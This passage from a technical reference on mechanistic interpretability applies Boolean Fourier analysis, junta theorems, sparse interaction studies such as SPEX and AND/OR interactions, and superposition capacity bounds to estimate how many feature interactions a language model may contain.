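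Friedgut's junta theorem goes further and limits the number of variables. According to O'Donnell, a Boolean function with total influence *I* agrees, on all but a share ε of inputs, with some function of at most 2^(*CI*/ε) variables, where *C* is a constant. The limit doesn't depend on *n*, so it would be the same for a thousand features or a billion, but it grows exponentially with total influence. If *C* were 1 and ε were 10%, the limit would be about 1,000 variables for a total influence of 1, a million for 2 and a billion for 3 (calculation for this reference). A billion is more features than any published dictionary has.

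A function built from a few layers of logic gates also has little weight on large sets. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved this in 1993 for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate. For a circuit with *s* gates in *D* layers, at most a share ε of the weight is on sets larger than about (log(*s*/ε))^(*D* − 1) × log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. With a million gates, three layers and ε = 1%, this size is about 4,700 features if the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2 (calculation for this reference). The theorem doesn't cover circuits made of threshold units, which are closer to what a neural network uses.

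Because the weights add up to 1, no Boolean function can have more than 100 coefficients of size 0.1 or more, or more than 10,000 of size 0.01 or more, however many features there are. But these large terms can't summarise a function if most of its weight is spread over a vast number of small terms.

### Finding the variables

Even if a feature depends on only *k* others, we still have to find them. The simplest method is to test every set of *k* features. In a dictionary of 30 million, that means 4.5 × 10²¹ tests for triples alone. Faster algorithms exist for juntas in general, but their running time still grows as the number of variables, *n*, raised to a power proportional to *k*.

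The search can be very hard when a feature is the parity of three others. Every single input and every pair then has a coefficient of zero, so the right triple can be found only by testing it directly. The search is much easier if each input can push the output in only one direction. In that case, as O'Donnell shows, the size of each input's own coefficient equals its influence. Estimating the *n* single-input coefficients would then be enough to identify every relevant feature, given enough samples to detect the weakest one.

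A related problem is to reconstruct a whole function of degree *d* from random samples of its inputs and outputs. The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan estimates every coefficient for sets of up to *d* variables. The number of samples in their guarantee grows roughly as *n*ᵈ, where *n* is the number of variables. For 30 million features, degree 2, an average squared error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee uses about 7 × 10¹⁷ samples (calculation for this reference).

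*Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) showed that far fewer samples are enough, with the number growing only with log *n* for a fixed degree and accuracy. The method estimates the same coefficients but discards those below a cutoff. A bound on the sizes of a low-degree function's coefficients guarantees that the discarded ones add up to little. The theorem covers any low-degree function with outputs between −1 and 1, not only Boolean ones.

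In the example above, the formula in their proof gives at least 126 million samples. Increasing the dictionary from 30 million to 1 billion features would add only about 18% (calculations for this reference). They also proved that the number of samples must grow with log *n* for any method, because with too few samples, two variables could easily match on every sample. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) extended the result to variables with more than two values.

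These savings are in data, not computation, because the algorithm still estimates a coefficient for each of 450 trillion pairs. The samples are also unlike any text, because they are drawn uniformly from all 2ⁿ combinations. About 15 million of the 30 million features would be on in each sample, compared with about 235 on an average Haiku token.

### Many terms, few weights

A transcoder feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If each of its *n* inputs is either on or off, this is a linear threshold function. *n* weights and one threshold describe it completely, but its Fourier expansion can have a huge number of terms.

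The majority function on 101 features is a threshold function with equal weights. Every set with an odd number of features has a nonzero coefficient, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Single features account for 64% of the weight. Another 11% is spread over 166,650 triples, each with a coefficient of −0.0008, and the remaining 25% is on sets of five or more (calculations for this reference). Dropping every term with a coefficient smaller than 0.001 in magnitude would therefore lose more than a third of the weight.

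Parity, by contrast, has only one Fourier term, but no single threshold can compute it even for two inputs, for the same reason that no Haiku feature could detect sums equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. So the number of interactions and the length of the shortest description are different measures, and neither limits the other. The majority function has about 10³⁰ interactions, yet a list of 101 weights describes it exactly.

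Some questions are also easier to answer from the weights than from an expansion. To find out whether any combination of inputs can activate a feature, one can switch on every input with a positive weight, switch off the rest and compare the total with the threshold. If at most 235 inputs can be on at once, one adds up the 235 largest positive weights instead. This covers every possible combination of that feature's inputs, including those that no text has produced. But it works for only one step, because the inputs are themselves features with thresholds, and the earlier layers may be unable to produce the combination with the largest total.

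Threshold functions also can't be as sensitive as parity. O'Donnell proves that among functions where turning an input on never turns the output off, majority has the largest total influence, about 0.8 × √*n* for *n* inputs. Swapping on and off for the inputs with negative weights turns any threshold function into such a function. A feature that is a threshold on 100 others therefore has a total influence of at most about 8, while the parity of 100 features has a total influence of 100 (calculation for this reference). Several layers of threshold units don't have this limit, since 20 ReLU neurons can compute the parity of 20 inputs.

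### When features are rarely on

Influence, weight and closeness to a junta are all averages over inputs in which each variable is independently on half the time. With 30 million such variables, the chance that 235 or fewer are on is about one in 10 to the power of 9 million (calculation for this reference). A theorem about these averages could hold for a feature and still give no information about how the feature behaves on text.

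The standard remedy is to let each variable be on with a probability *p* other than one half. An input with *m* of its *n* variables on then has probability *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The Fourier expansion needs new values for on and off, chosen so that each variable has an average of 0 and an average square of 1:

on = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)  off = −√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

When *p* is one half, these values are again +1 and −1. For an average feature in Haiku's largest dictionary, which is on for about one token in 128,000, they are 357 and −0.0028. The products of these new variables form the *p*-biased expansion, and their weights again measure how much each set contributes to the output's variation.

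The bias can change which interactions matter. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how much of the variation in the AND and the OR of two independent features comes from their interaction. The rest comes from the two features separately.

| Share of tokens on which each feature is on | Pair's share in AND | Pair's share in OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 5% |
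| 1 in 128,000 | 99.998% | 0.0004% |

With fair bits, AND and OR are symmetric, so single features explain both equally well. With rare features, OR is almost exactly the sum of two separate effects, while AND is almost entirely an interaction. A test of single features would therefore work very well for OR and fail for AND. The AND would also be on for only about one token in 16 billion, so leaving it out would hardly affect an average error.

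Parity is easy to approximate when features are rare. If 20 independent features are each on for one token in 128,000, two or more are on together only about once in 86 million tokens (calculation for this reference). On all other tokens, their parity equals the sum of their on/off values. The parity function still has degree 20, but this sum has degree 1 and would almost never be wrong on ordinary text.

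The Nisan–Szegedy bound still holds because it doesn't involve probabilities, but it requires the function to have degree *d* over all combinations of inputs, including those that never occur. Valyuzhenich notes that Filmus and Ihringer proved a similar result for inputs with a fixed number of ones. That setting is closer to dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active on each token.

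Friedgut's theorem is more of a problem. *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) says it extends easily to biased variables, but the size of the junta then depends on *p*. When *p* is very small, the junta may have to be large even if the total influence is low. Suppose a feature is on whenever at least one of 128,000 other features is on, and each of those is on for one token in 128,000, independently. The feature is on for about 63% of tokens. If we measure an input's influence as the chance that redrawing it changes the output, the total over all inputs is only about 0.7. Yet knowing 1,000 of the inputs would barely improve on always guessing "on", which is wrong 37% of the time (calculations for this reference).

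For rare variables, Hatami (2010), in *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences*, replaced juntas with pseudo-juntas. Roughly, a pseudo-junta's output depends on only a few variables on an average input, though which ones can change from input to input. The 128,000-input feature is an example, because the list of inputs that are on always determines its output, and that list usually has at most two entries. This resembles what researchers find when they explain single prompts. It supports the hope that each answer has a short explanation, but not that each feature has a short list of inputs. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) still lists as open whether Hatami's bound on the size of a pseudo-junta can be improved to one that is only exponential in the total influence.

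All these results for rare variables assume that the variables are independent, which features are not. Without absorption, for example, the "starts with L" feature is on whenever the "lion" feature is, so the AND of the two is identical to the "lion" feature and adds nothing on real text. When features are correlated, the products in the expansion overlap, and their separate weights no longer add up to the total variation. Different expansions can also fit the same text perfectly, as the earlier functions 2*c* + 2*d* and 4*cd* did, so the interactions a researcher finds depend on the fitting method as well as on the model.

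### Which functions transformers favour

Transformers might learn functions with few interactions even though they can represent functions with more. Much of the evidence concerns sensitivity, the number of bits in an input that would each change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity over all inputs is the total influence. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) summarises 2023 work in which Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on Boolean functions and found that they tended to learn less sensitive functions than did LSTMs, an older type of network. Later studies, up to 2025, added theoretical and experimental support. *Trapped by simplicity* also argues that this tendency makes some functions harder for transformers to learn when the input bits are noisy.

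Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked for the source of this preference. They studied transformers that read a string of *N* bits and give one on/off answer. They proved that, once *N* is large enough, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has many input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. With *D* dimensions and *L* layers, the number of such strings is at least *N* to the power [(*D* − 1)/(2*L*) − 5]. For 64 dimensions and four layers, the exponent is about 2.9 (calculation for this reference).

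Parity has no strings of this kind, because flipping any bit changes its output, so almost every choice of parameters must fail to compute it on long enough inputs. The prevalence of insensitive functions doesn't fully explain this, since a Boolean function chosen at random has at least one such string only about 63% of the time, as Kövér and colleagues point out. In their experiments, randomly initialised transformers had sensitivities heavily skewed towards zero, and this bias remained after training. The trained models learned majority reliably at moderate lengths but didn't reach the right sensitivities for parity.

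The functions that are easy for transformers aren't the ones with few relevant variables, so this result doesn't support a short list of interactions. The same proof rules out a function that copies its first bit, because flipping that bit changes the output on every string. Yet this function has one relevant variable, degree 1 and a total influence of 1. The proof does not rule out majority, which depends on every bit and has a total influence that grows with √*N*. If features inside a language model resembled majority, they would be insensitive on most inputs and still have a very large fan-in.

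The proof also concerns strings that grow without limit, whereas transformers in the experiments learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. The main theorem sets to zero a small constant that transformers normally add when they rescale their activations, to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that if the constant is included, a transformer of their kind eventually fails on every function whose output depends on its input. So these limits are a poor guide to what a model does on a prompt of ordinary length.

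These results don't apply directly to dictionary features, because the variables in these studies are bits at different positions in the input. Algorithms that recover sparse expansions from language models likewise treat parts of the prompt as variables. A dictionary feature is an intermediate result, computed from other features that are rarely active and correlated. Low sensitivity at the output also doesn't limit the interactions inside the model, because the features behind an insensitive output can themselves be sensitive. For example, if two features both compute the parity of the same 20 inputs and their effects on a logit cancel, flipping any one input changes both features but leaves the logit unchanged.

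## Measured numbers of interactions among inputs

Researchers have counted interactions among the parts of a prompt more thoroughly than interactions among dictionary features. They mask some of the words, run the model and record one number, such as the logit of its answer, then repeat with other words masked. A prompt of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible masks, so the recorded number is a function of *n* on/off variables and has a Fourier expansion. The number of terms needed to reproduce this function is a count of interactions for that prompt.

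### Sparse expansions of a model's output

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the positive sentiment comes from the double negative. But a 100-word text has about 79 million sets of up to five words (calculation for this reference), too many to test one at a time. SPEX avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few have large coefficients.

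SPEX first runs the model on 256 masks with a regular structure. A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of a huge number of sets of words. If only one coefficient in a total is large, the total is close to that coefficient. To identify its set, SPEX repeats the runs with the masking of certain words reversed, which flips the coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of those words. After enough repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code determines which words to reverse, so SPEX can still identify the set if a few signs are wrong. SPEX builds three groups of totals in this way, subtracts each coefficient it finds from the totals that contain it, and searches again.

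Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with a small classifier on film reviews, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two question sets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or sorting. Accuracy here is the share of the output's variation over random masks that an expansion explains.

| Task and masked unit | Units in the input | Coefficients found | Accuracy of SPEX | Best additive method |
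|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, words | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

These counts include single words and sentences, so the number of true interactions is smaller. The counts also fall as inputs get longer, but accuracy mostly falls too, so long texts may not involve fewer interactions. In the longest reviews, 82 coefficients leave 29% of the variation unexplained, which could come from a few missed terms or millions of tiny ones.

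The number of inputs that interact together depends on the task. For short inputs, Kang and colleagues could also run methods that include every set of inputs up to a chosen size. In reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words explained 84% of the variation, adding pairs raised this to 96%, and adding triples raised it to 99%. In HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, single sentences explained 38%, adding pairs raised this to 63%, adding triples raised it to 77%, and adding sets of four raised it to 84%.

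Kang and colleagues report that most of the sets SPEX finds have fewer than five members. However, their settings guarantee recovery only for sets of up to five members, and only for smaller sets when some of the signs are wrong. The small size of the recovered sets is therefore partly a result of the method. They also acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the output has no sparse structure.

A random mask hides about half the input, so high accuracy means that the expansion predicts the model's output on badly damaged texts. The model may respond differently to ordinary edits.

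### Fitted trees and attention heads

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs for one prompt. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached similar accuracy with about a tenth as many. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly. For reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images, keeping only the 200 or so largest coefficients gave about the same accuracy as keeping all of them.

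Trees suit this task because the large coefficients tend to be hierarchical. When a set had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets made by leaving out one member did too.

Some of this hierarchy may come from the Fourier expansion itself. If an output depends only on the AND of five words, all 32 subsets of those words, including the empty set, have coefficients of equal size (calculation for this reference). The hierarchy is then perfect, even though the output doesn't change until all five words are present. Butler and colleagues also tested the trees on an artificial function with ten large coefficients, each for a set of five inputs, and none for smaller sets. The trees did poorly, so a search based on them could miss interactions among inputs whose smaller subsets have no large coefficients.

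Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers. In each group, they switched off random selections of the 96 heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions each time. In later layers, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The model kept more of its accuracy on new questions when the researchers chose which heads to remove using the fitted interactions rather than an additive method.

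They report what share of the variation the interactions account for, but not the number of interactions. The three groups contain 13,680 pairs of heads, or 2.6% of the 523,776 pairs in the model (calculation for this reference). Even a full count for heads would be hard to apply to a dictionary with tens of thousands of times as many units.

### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has spent several years on a different expansion. For a set *S* of inputs, the interaction effect is

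*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *u*(*T*)

where the sum runs over all subsets *T* of *S*. Here *u*(*T*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *T* are visible, minus its output when every input is masked. For a pair, *I*(*S*) is the same as the joint effect defined earlier. Each effect behaves like an AND, since it contributes to the output only when every member of *S* is visible. These effects are the coefficients of the earlier expansion in 0s and 1s, which is always exact, so what researchers have to find out is how many of the 2ⁿ effects are large.

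Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that the number is limited under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than *M* of the *n* inputs.
- On average, the model's confidence never falls as more inputs become visible.
- Confidence doesn't drop too quickly as inputs disappear. If *ū*(*m*) is the average of *u* when *m* inputs are visible, then *ū*(*m*′) ≥ (*m*′/*m*)ᵖ *ū*(*m*) for every smaller number *m*′.

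With *p* = 1.5, for example, a model given half the inputs must keep at least 35% of its average gain in confidence (calculation for this reference). Under these conditions, the number of interactions of order *k* above a cutoff τ grows at most as *n*^(*p* + δ)/(τ|η|), where δ is a correction that the proof also bounds and η is the share of the order-*k* effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. The bound becomes very weak if the effects cancel almost completely.

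Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences with three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten words from each sentence, which gives 1,024 possible subsets, and counted an interaction if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one. The models averaged 29, 51 and 30 interactions per sentence, while the bound was about 200 to 300. The measured *p* was around 0.9 to 1.5.

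Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the condition on average confidence. The rest had more interactions, 43 to 80 on average, which is still sparse. The condition on order was weak in this test because Ren and colleagues set *M* to 9, which excludes only the set of all ten words.

They also describe functions that aren't sparse in this expansion, including parity, periodic functions and an OR of many inputs. For example, the OR of ten words has 1,023 nonzero AND effects, all of the same size (calculation for this reference). They argue that such an OR is a single concept, like recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches.

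The group's later work therefore includes OR effects as a second kind of interaction. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) fitted both kinds to image classifiers and to language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With ten words, phrases or image patches as inputs, there are 2,048 possible effects. A smaller test used nine parts of three-dimensional objects. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and larger models had about as many as smaller ones. The 100 largest interactions explained 99.7% of the variation over all masks.

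The high accuracy in the 2026 result shows that, with ten inputs, the small effects do not add up to much on average. This answers the possible objection that interactions below the cutoff could be large in total. In the 2023 test, more than 950 interactions fell below 5% of the largest. If they all had the same sign, they could in principle have added up to nearly 50 times the largest (calculation for this reference).

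But the fitting method is designed to find few interactions. It minimises the total size of the effects while keeping the error on every mask below a small tolerance. With 2,048 adjustable effects and only 1,024 outputs to match, it can choose the sparsest of many solutions. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found sparser interactions with its extraction method than with the original definition. The figures of 10 to 79 are therefore best read as the length of a short description of the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible description.

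Kang and colleagues also warn that AND interactions can amplify small random variations in the output, which they say made an earlier algorithm fail in practice. Ren and colleagues had described the same problem. An effect for a set of *k* inputs adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so for ten inputs the random part is typically 32 times as large as in a single output (calculation for this reference). They recommend ignoring small noise and cite a method for estimating and removing it. This makes the expansion sparser but may also remove weak but real interactions.

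The group's counts can't be compared directly with those from SPEX, because an AND of five inputs is one interaction in the group's scheme but 32 coefficients in a Fourier expansion. Both sets of results show that a few dozen to a few hundred terms can describe much of a model's behaviour on one masked prompt.

### One input and all inputs

A model can have few interactions on each input but many in total. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has learned a separate effect for every pair of words. A sentence of ten different words contains only 45 pairs, out of 1,013 possible sets of two or more words. The interactions in each such sentence look sparse, and none has an order above 2, but the model has about 50 million of them. If it had learned an effect for every triple instead, each sentence would have 120 interactions and the model about 167 billion (calculations for this reference).

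The total number of different interactions depends on how often the same ones recur. Suppose only 50 of the 27,495 active pairs on a typical Haiku token matter. The 16 billion training tokens of Haiku's largest dictionary then contain 800 billion occurrences of pairs that matter. If each pair occurs a million times on average, there are 800,000 different pairs, which one person could review in about seven years at a minute each. If each occurs only a thousand times on average, there are 800 million different pairs, and the review would take nearly 7,000 person-years (calculations for this reference).

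Studies of masked inputs give only limited evidence about how often the same interactions recur across inputs. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) pools the AND and OR interactions from 100 inputs and typically finds no more than 5,000 strong ones, an average of at most 50 per input. This is a total over all the inputs, so it doesn't show how many are repeats.

Zhang and colleagues tested recurrence more directly. Their list of the 100 most common interactions among nine parts of the face, in photographs of people with glasses, covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. A similar list for nine parts of a motorbike covered 68.7%. These cases favour recurrence, because every face has the same nine parts, and nine parts allow only about 1,000 different effects however many photographs there are. Sentences don't share a fixed set of parts,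 and the number of possible word combinations grows with the vocabulary.

High-order interactions may recur less than low-order ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on separate halves of the same dataset and compared their interactions. The classifiers shared more than 70% of the total effect of single inputs, but only about 33% of the total effect of interactions of order six.

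Ren and colleagues argue that interactions must recur, because otherwise the network would encode an "explosively large" number of them. This argument works only if we already know that the total is small, which is the point in question.

Even on a single prompt, counts for inputs may not carry over to dictionary features. Ten hand-picked words are far fewer than 235 active features, and the studies leave the rest of the sentence in place. A dictionary can also represent an interaction among inputs as a single feature, like Haiku's feature for a final 6 and a final 9. Conversely, interactions inside the model can cancel before they reach the output, as in the earlier parity example.

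### Joint effects among dictionary features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured joint effects among SAE features directly. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They removed random subsets of these features, left everything else at that point unchanged, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a prediction and 128 to test it. Their main measure is the share of variation that the best additive prediction does not explain.

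This share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often small. In Mistral-7B, for instance, it was about 2% for a subject–verb agreement task, compared with 12% when randomly rotated directions replaced the SAE's features. The effects of the SAE's features were closer to additive than those of rotated directions in all 18 comparisons, which is some of the best evidence that learned features have mostly low-order effects on a given prompt. Factual recall was less additive than copying or subject–verb agreement in all three main models.

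Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 cases, and the average correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was much larger when Ma and colleagues used combinations of features to steer a model on a set of difficult exam questions. The correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78, which still left much of the ranking unexplained.

The unexplained share can be small even when the joint effect is large. For the earlier output *a* + *b* + 3*ab*, the best additive prediction leaves only 15% of the variation unexplained, although the joint effect is larger than the two separate effects combined (calculation for this reference). The share is small because the prediction is fitted to combinations as well as to single features, so each feature's fitted effect includes part of the interaction.

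Ma and colleagues measured shares of variation and did not count the pairs with an appreciable joint effect. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, which is less than 0.5% of the active pairs on a typical Haiku token (calculation for this reference). The 16 features also change from prompt to prompt.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports results for individual pairs, but in a model of single cells instead of language. It describes an earlier test of 20 pairs of SAE features, in which both features in a pair came from the same biological pathway. In every pair, removing both features had less effect than the sum of removing each one, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper's own test of eight triples showed still more redundancy. All 20 pairs therefore had a joint effect, but features from one pathway are likely to overlap in function,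 so the result can't be extended to pairs chosen at random.

Another approach builds interactions into the dictionary. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features to an SAE's decoder and finds that the strongest terms reflect more than how often the features occur together. But these terms help reconstruct the model's activations, and a pair can matter for reconstruction without having any joint effect on what the model does next.

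## How many conjunctions a network can compute

These experiments cover a few parts of a prompt or a few features at a time, so they can't give a total for a whole model. Another approach is to ask how many conjunctions a model has room for.

The simplest way to compute the AND of two features is to give it its own neuron, like the earlier hidden unit ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). With one neuron per pair, a model can't compute more conjunctions than it has neurons. A hypothetical model with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons could compute 5 million. At a minute each, one person could review them in about 42 years of full-time work (calculation for this reference).

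A layer would exceed this limit through computation in superposition, in which several functions share each neuron, so the layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

### Fourteen neurons for 28 pairs

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni introduced the problem of computing many ANDs this way, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) developed a solution. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. The average output of all the neurons that read both features in a pair indicates whether both are on.

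A small example with chosen rather than random subsets shows why this works. Eight features are placed at the corners of a cube, which gives 28 pairs. The layer has 14 neurons, and each reads four corners. Six neurons read the corners of a face, six read the corners of a rectangle formed by two opposite edges, and two read four corners with no edge between any two of them. Any two corners then share exactly three neurons, and any three corners share exactly one.

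Suppose *a* and *c* are on and the other six features are off.

| Pair | Neurons that read both | How many of them fire | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *c* (both on) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| *a* and *b* (one on) | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| *b* and *d* (both off) | 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1/3 |

A cutoff of 1/2 gives the right answer for all 28 pairs, whichever two features are on. But the method relies on sparsity. When four features are on, some pairs with only one feature on have an average of 1. A pair with both features on also has an average of 1 when no other features are on, so no fixed cutoff can distinguish the two cases (calculations for this reference).

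The saving grows quickly with the number of features. If at most two features are on at once and each neuron reads a random quarter of all the features, 2,500 neurons are enough for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, and about 5,000 are enough for the 500 billion pairs of a million features. With 235 of the million features on, as on an average Haiku token, each neuron would have to read a smaller subset, and the method would need about 200 million neurons to read every pair correctly on a typical input (calculations for this reference).

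Hänni and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log *n*, where *n* is the number of features. The power in their proof is 8, and Shi and colleagues point out that (log *n*)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem is not a practical estimate.

These results assume that each feature reaches the layer through its own input. If the features already share dimensions, interference between them also affects the layer's computation. Hänni and colleagues proved that about √*n* neurons are enough to compute all pairs in this case, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their abstract gives a higher figure, *n*^(2/3), which matches their result for circuits with many layers. In those circuits, every second layer removes interference before it can build up.

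A network can also make conjunctions readable from its activations without using them. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights does this for every pair of features. Reading from a model's activations whether two features are both on therefore doesn't show that later layers use this information. For the same reason, Hänni and colleagues are cautious about how many of the features found by SAEs a model uses.

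### Choosing which pairs to compute

A trained model presumably needs particular conjunctions rather than every pair. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how large a network must be to compute any list of *M* ANDs, in any order, if only its parameters can change between lists. The table gives their bounds without constant factors.

| | Minimum | Enough in their construction |
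|---|---|---|
| Parameters | *M* log *M* bits in total | *M* (log *M*)² parameters |
| Neurons per layer | √(*M* log *M*) | √*M* × log *M* |

The abstract gives √(*M* log *M*) neurons for the construction too, but the proofs establish the slightly larger number in the table.

The minimum comes from a counting argument. *M* ANDs can appear in *M*! different orders, and a network with the same parameters always gives the same outputs. Each order therefore needs different parameter values, which takes log₂(*M*!) bits, or roughly *M* log₂ *M*. The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share, below half, of test inputs that each switch on one pair from the list. Converting bits to neurons also requires assuming square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter.

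The all-pairs construction does not contradict this bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the two results concern different tasks. For the roughly *n*²/2 pairs of *n* features, the bound would require at least about *n* neurons, while Hänni and colleagues need only about √*n*. Computing all pairs is a single fixed function, so the parameters don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

In the construction by Adler and Shavit, each AND has its own random set of neurons, and both of its input features write to that set. A bias of −1 and an average over the set then produce the answer, as in the cube. This works well for features that appear in few ANDs, but features that appear in more than *M*^(1/4) of them would write to too many neurons. When both inputs are such features, the construction assigns random sets to the inputs instead. A third method handles pairs with only one such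 feature.

The construction computes every AND without error if at most two features are on. For *v* active features, the number of neurons rises by a factor that includes *v* × 2ᵛ. When *v* is 235, *v* × 2ᵛ is about 10⁷³ (calculation for this reference), so the guarantee is useless at Haiku's level of activity. Nobody has shown that such a large increase is necessary.

The lower bound implies that a layer of *w* neurons can compute at most about *w*²/log *w* freely chosen ANDs. Assuming constants of 1 and base-2 logarithms, a layer of 50,000 neurons could compute up to 160 million. The hypothetical model with 100 such layers could then compute 16 billion conjunctions instead of 5 million, and reviewing them would take about 130,000 person-years instead of 42 (calculations for this reference).

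### An information limit on arbitrary pairs

The same kind of counting gives a limit that doesn't depend on how the network is built. The calculations in this part were made for this reference, but Adler and Shavit use a similar argument for unordered lists of ANDs.

There are C(*N*, *M*) ways to choose *M* pairs from *N* possible ones. To specify an arbitrary choice, the parameters must therefore store at least log₂ C(*N*, *M*) bits. When *M* is much smaller than *N*, this is close to

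*M* × log₂(e*N*/*M*)

where e is about 2.718.

Haiku's largest dictionary has 4.5 × 10¹⁴ possible pairs. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has a dictionary of this size and can store 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.6 trillion bits in total. Specifying 300 billion pairs takes about 12 bits per pair, which uses all of this capacity. *M* is therefore at most about 3 × 10¹¹, or less than 0.1% of all pairs.

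The figure of 3.6 bits is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits, and even at 16 bits the limit is below half a percent.

| Bits stored per parameter | Largest arbitrary set of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.03% |
| 3.6 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.07% |
| 8 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.17% |
| 16 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 0.37% |

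These limits are generous because they assume the model stores nothing except which pairs interact. If it must also store which of the 30 million features each pair activates, each entry takes another 25 bits, and the limit at 3.6 bits per parameter falls to about 90 billion pairs. At the same rate, a model that stores only which triples interact, and not what they activate, can store about 98 billion of them, or one in every 46 billion possible triples.

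A set of pairs that follows a pattern can take far less space than an arbitrary one. Suppose a rule divides the features into two equal groups and makes every feature in one group interact with every feature in the other. This produces 2.25 × 10¹⁴ interactions, half of all possible pairs. Recording the groups takes only one bit per feature, or 30 million bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's assumed storage. If a model's interactions follow rules like this, it can have far more than 3 × 10¹¹ of them, and a list of rules would describe them much better than a list of pairs.

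The limit doesn't apply to interference weights either. The features' directions determine all of these weights together, and training doesn't set each one separately, so almost every pair of features can have one without using more storage.

The limit also assumes a fixed dictionary, but the same parameters could give a different set of pairs under another dictionary. Even if all these objections failed, reviewing 3 × 10¹¹ pairs at one minute each would take about 2.5 million person-years.

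### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In 2025, as a test case for *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were nonzero at a time. A naive solution would give 50 of the inputs one neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than that, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

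Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation, which they first posted in June 2025. The network carried its inputs forward in a residual stream, along random directions that overlapped slightly. They showed that this was equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

**y** = ReLU(**x**) + **R** **x**

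where **R** mixes small amounts of the other inputs into each target. When they set **R** to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network that had already learned with the mixing term lost its advantage when they continued training without it. Up to a point, increasing **R** increased the advantage.

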